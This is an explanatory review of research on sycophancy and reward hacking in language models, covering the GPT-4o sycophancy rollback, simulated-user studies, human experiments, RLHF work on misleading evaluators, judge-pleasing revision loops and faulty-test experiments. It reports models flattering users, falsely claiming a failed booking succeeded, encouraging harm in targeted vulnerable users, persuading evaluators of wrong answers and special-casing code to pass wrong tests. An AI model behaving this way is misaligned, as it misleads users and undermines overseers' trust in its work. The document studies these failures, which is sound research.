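The best-known case of sycophancy in a released assistant followed a change in the reward. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

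OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account describing several changes in the update, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. Its "early assessment" was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

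Before launch, some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and so did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI trusted those results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

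The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem. They measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in them. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

Williams and colleagues had studied this kind of training in simulation the year before. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, most of them played by the same model. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views. In another setting, a ticket booking failed without the user seeing it. Because users gave poor ratings when told about the error,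 the assistant learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to discourage them from travelling.

The harm could be limited to some users. In a therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users reward harmful validation. The assistant learned to recognise these users and encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. Recognising them was easier than it would be with real people, because the prompts described them as gullible or overdependent. But the result shows how an average over all users could miss harm to a small group.

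Attempts to prevent these behaviours had limited success. Mixing safety data into training barely reduced them, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training.

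These results occurred only because the simulated users rewarded bad advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real people do the same, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

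Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9–15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Afterwards they were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they were in the right, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic advice.

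The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the gap in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism. Training on those ratings would still reward agreement. Every participant also took the side of the person asking for advice, so we can't tell from the results whether an outside rater would have rewarded agreement less.

Released models often validated what users had done. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them on 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

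### Disputes over measurement

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the common methods for measuring sycophancy and found no study in their sample that measured how people perceive it. They also argue that the methods capture different things. A model that adapts to a user's stated background may be personalising sensibly, while one that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may be unstable. They recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", when a study involves no human judgement.

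Cheng's experiments, which were not in that sample, fill part of this gap. They suggest that people's perception alone is an unreliable test of sycophancy, because participants often described sycophantic assistants as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who can't recognise sycophancy in a conversation about themselves are unlikely to give it a thumbs-down.

Researchers also dispute whether factual sycophancy has much to do with approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models give too much weight to claims in the prompt, whoever makes them. They gave multiple-choice questions to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert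 or a reference work, than when it came from the user. It made little difference whether the prompt said that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would.

This is evidence against the idea that the models adjust their answers to whoever is watching. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, because training on approval could create a habit that persists when no user is present.

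The same study found that Opus 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 partly because it rarely changed its answer for anyone, including trustworthy sources. In a test where half the suggestions were right and half were wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a trustworthy source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Instructions warning the models against sycophancy also made them less responsive to good sources.

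Developers' own tests can give a different impression of the same model. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Sonnet 5 can be less sycophantic than an earlier model and still accept most suggestions in a multiple-choice test.

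## Do models learn to mislead their evaluators, and can they exploit a judge without further training?

Careful readers can often spot padding and flattery, but a wrong answer with a convincing argument is harder to catch, and an evaluator who accepts it may reward the model for it. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing by asking people to check a model's answers from before and after training.

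### Checking answers against the clock

In the reading task, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, then argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Few people could read the whole passage in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

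The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the students, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

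Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely moved.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right, rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points after RLHF. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise doesn't come from the trained model failing on different questions.

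Carelessness is unlikely to explain the evaluators' extra errors after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't account for the increase.

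After RLHF, the model's wrong answers were more coherent and seemed better supported, so a quick check was less likely to expose them. Its faulty programs were harder to read but more often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. On one problem, its program passed every test an evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program it wrote before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

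As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people check 160 of the original 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because this reward did not encourage the model to explain itself well. The results suggest that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers persuasive.

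The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

### Problems in the training setup

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard RLHF pipeline, in which the misleading behaviour arose without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this. They re-ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model and got the same pattern, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model released with the code already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

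The cause seemed to be missing information. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could judge whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether it matched the text. The code cut the story at a few hundred tokens, so the model being trained received only the beginning. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text contained enough information to settle the question, it judged the text insufficient in 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples.

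An appendix to the original paper leaves the passage out of its list of the reward model's inputs, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model with so little information can't learn to be right and will naturally learn to be persuasive. Wen's control casts some doubt on the claim that such a model can't learn to be right. If the control used the same shortened stories, the model still found some clues to the correct answers when the reward depended on correctness.

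Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, told the model to reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. In the original experiment, it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out how much the story mattered, they reran the new setup with the story withheld from the reward model and shortened for the other model, as in the original. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they still found no reward hacking. So missing information alone doesn't explain the original result, even though they attribute the hacking entirely to it in their summary. The newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, but they didn't test which.

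Their finding also depends on counting reward hacking only when the reward rose and accuracy fell. This last run would still count as reward hacking under Wen's broader definition if the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance.

The critique re-ran only one of the three settings and included no human study, so we don't know how convincing the improved model's remaining errors were. A model can become more accurate while its mistakes become harder to catch. Suppose the false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Evaluators would have accepted a wrong answer on about 20% of all questions, down from 24%, even though each error was more likely to fool them.

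The programming setup had similar but milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Nobody has repeated this experiment without these limits.

### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They wrote that the flawed rewards were deliberate, but that they had not prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They argued that using a reward a model can exploit doesn't mean intending the exploitation, and that intentionality is a matter of degree. They also defended the shortened text as common in popular training software, and wrote that the largest companies may be able to afford training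 on long texts but many others can't.

They said that withholding the story from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long source for every answer. Their results give this some support. Even with the passage available, evaluators misjudged 41–43% of the starting model's answers, which isn't far from guessing. But this reward model could never catch an invented quotation, which a person with the passage can sometimes do. The comparison is weakest for the task-specific reward model, because it learned from the judgements of people who had no time limit. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier work that inspired this design had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

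The critique doesn't undermine the human study, because the flaws were in the training and not in how people checked the answers. Wen's evaluators did accept more wrong answers after RLHF. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn arguments from a reward computed without access to the truth and then use them to mislead people who have some access to it. It doesn't establish that RLHF usually has this effect when models have the information they need, and the setup may account for much of the effect's size in the reading task. The critique applies less to the programming result, but the reward there came from a rule that the researchers wrote to imitate hurried checking, so this result is weak evidence about reward models trained on preference data.

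Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. The GPT‑4o episode and the simulations by Williams and colleagues, described earlier, both involved user feedback. There is less evidence that training on annotator feedback has led models to mislead.

In other experiments, approval rose alongside misleading language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, an increase of 48% over the starting model. RLHF also increased four kinds of misleading language on the Marketplace benchmark, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). These measurements cover the language in the answers, not how often readers ended up believing something false.

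AI judges can be as easy to convince as human evaluators. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) examined judges that score answers without a reference answer. These judges mostly measured plausibility, and a model trained on their scores learned to produce wrong answers that they accepted. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before scoring, its false positive rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. This should work best on problems the judge can solve, since a judge that makes the same mistake as the model will still accept the wrong answer.

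### Revising to please a judge

A similar problem can occur with no training at all, when a finished model repeatedly revises its work in response to a judge. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. It needs only a simple loop:

1. A model writes or receives a draft.
2. A judge, often another copy of the same model, scores the draft and suggests improvements.
3. The first model revises the draft using the score and comments.
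4. The judge scores the new version, and the process repeats.

Each revision moves the draft towards what the judge rewards. Where the judge's preferences differ from the reader's, the score can keep rising after the draft has stopped improving. Unlike best-of-N, which only selects among finished answers, revision lets the judge's comments influence what the model writes next. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats training, selection and revision as three routes to the same failure, in which a system optimises a signal that represents the task inadequately.

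By later accounts, Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that models revising tweets to increase engagement also made them more toxic. A different team, Pan, He and colleagues (2024), asked in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* whether the judge's score could also diverge from the quality it was supposed to measure.

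The experiment used 23 personal essays that people wrote for college applications. One copy of a model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as the author, and another copy of the same model acted as the judge. The judge gave marks from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, as well as an overall mark and written advice. The author revised each essay five times. Twenty-three human annotators with a background in the humanities marked the essays using the same criteria. Three annotators read each version, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

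With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose and levelled off at a high value, while the annotators' marks fell in the final round. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the annotators' marks stopped improving after one revision or fell in the last few revisions.

The researchers also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 mark each essay without seeing the earlier drafts or comments. Its marks stayed close to the annotators', so the inflation didn't come simply from using an AI judge. This result also complicates Pan and colleagues' favoured explanation, that the author and judge share blind spots and the essays drift towards text that both overrate. If the text alone had caused the inflation, the fresh copy should have overrated it too. The judge may instead have raised its marks partly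 because it could see the author following its advice.

The result depended heavily on how many earlier rounds each copy could see. Pan and colleagues showed the author and the judge either one or three earlier rounds each, giving four combinations. When both copies saw the same number of rounds, the judge's marks clearly diverged from the annotators', and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each combination, the study could have missed a smaller gap.

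GPT-4 inflated its marks less, and the annotators' marks for its later revisions went up. Stronger models may therefore be less prone to this problem, but two models can't establish a trend, and both are now several generations old.

Developers have reported related problems in systems that automatically rewrite an agent's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a revision that added nothing of substance but suited the judge's preferred phrasing, and the score rose. The judge had been tuned on a small sample, and its exact agreement with human labels was 80% on that sample but only 51.9% on the full set.

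### Following faulty tests

In programming, the feedback often comes from automated tests, and those tests can be wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, studied how models respond to wrong tests. For each of 184 problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two of the four public tests, making both wrong. A model wrote a program, saw one public test that it failed, and revised the program up to eight times. Hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the program worked.

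| Share of programs passing the hidden tests | First attempt | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Same, with faulty tests included in training | 47.7% | 50.6% | 50.5% |

GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit a wrong test, then change it back when a correct test failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often built new errors on top of old ones, although its programs kept improving when the tests were sound. In one conversation, a model had already accepted a faulty test implying that 2 is not a prime number. When another faulty test expected 0 to be prime, the model added a line so that its program would treat 0 as prime. Such special cases were fairly rare in most models. More often, a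 model concluded that it had misunderstood the problem and began solving a different one.

This resembles the way assistants abandon correct answers when a user objects. Some deference is reasonable here too, since a failed test usually means the program is wrong. Half the public tests were faulty, probably a higher share than most programmers face, so the size of these losses may not carry over to ordinary work.

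Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplified the problem. They counted revisions in which a model changed its program to pass a faulty test while still passing all the correct public ones. After training, the count rose from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 8B and from 61 to 196 for a second small model, R1-Distill 8B. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because a model that programs better will pass the correct tests more often. The loss of accuracy over eight revisions changed much less, growing from 4.0 to 5.5 percentage points for Qwen3 and shrinking from 5.2 to 5.0 for R1-Distill.

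Including faulty tests in the training data worked well for Qwen3. The count fell from 855 to 85, and the model's programs improved over eight revisions instead of getting worse. For R1-Distill, the count fell from 196 to 119, but accuracy still fell by about two points. A model trained to disregard faulty tests might also ignore good ones. On a separate benchmark with sound tests, Qwen3's final accuracy dropped from 38.0% to 37.4%, but R1-Distill's rose from 31.2% to 32.3%.
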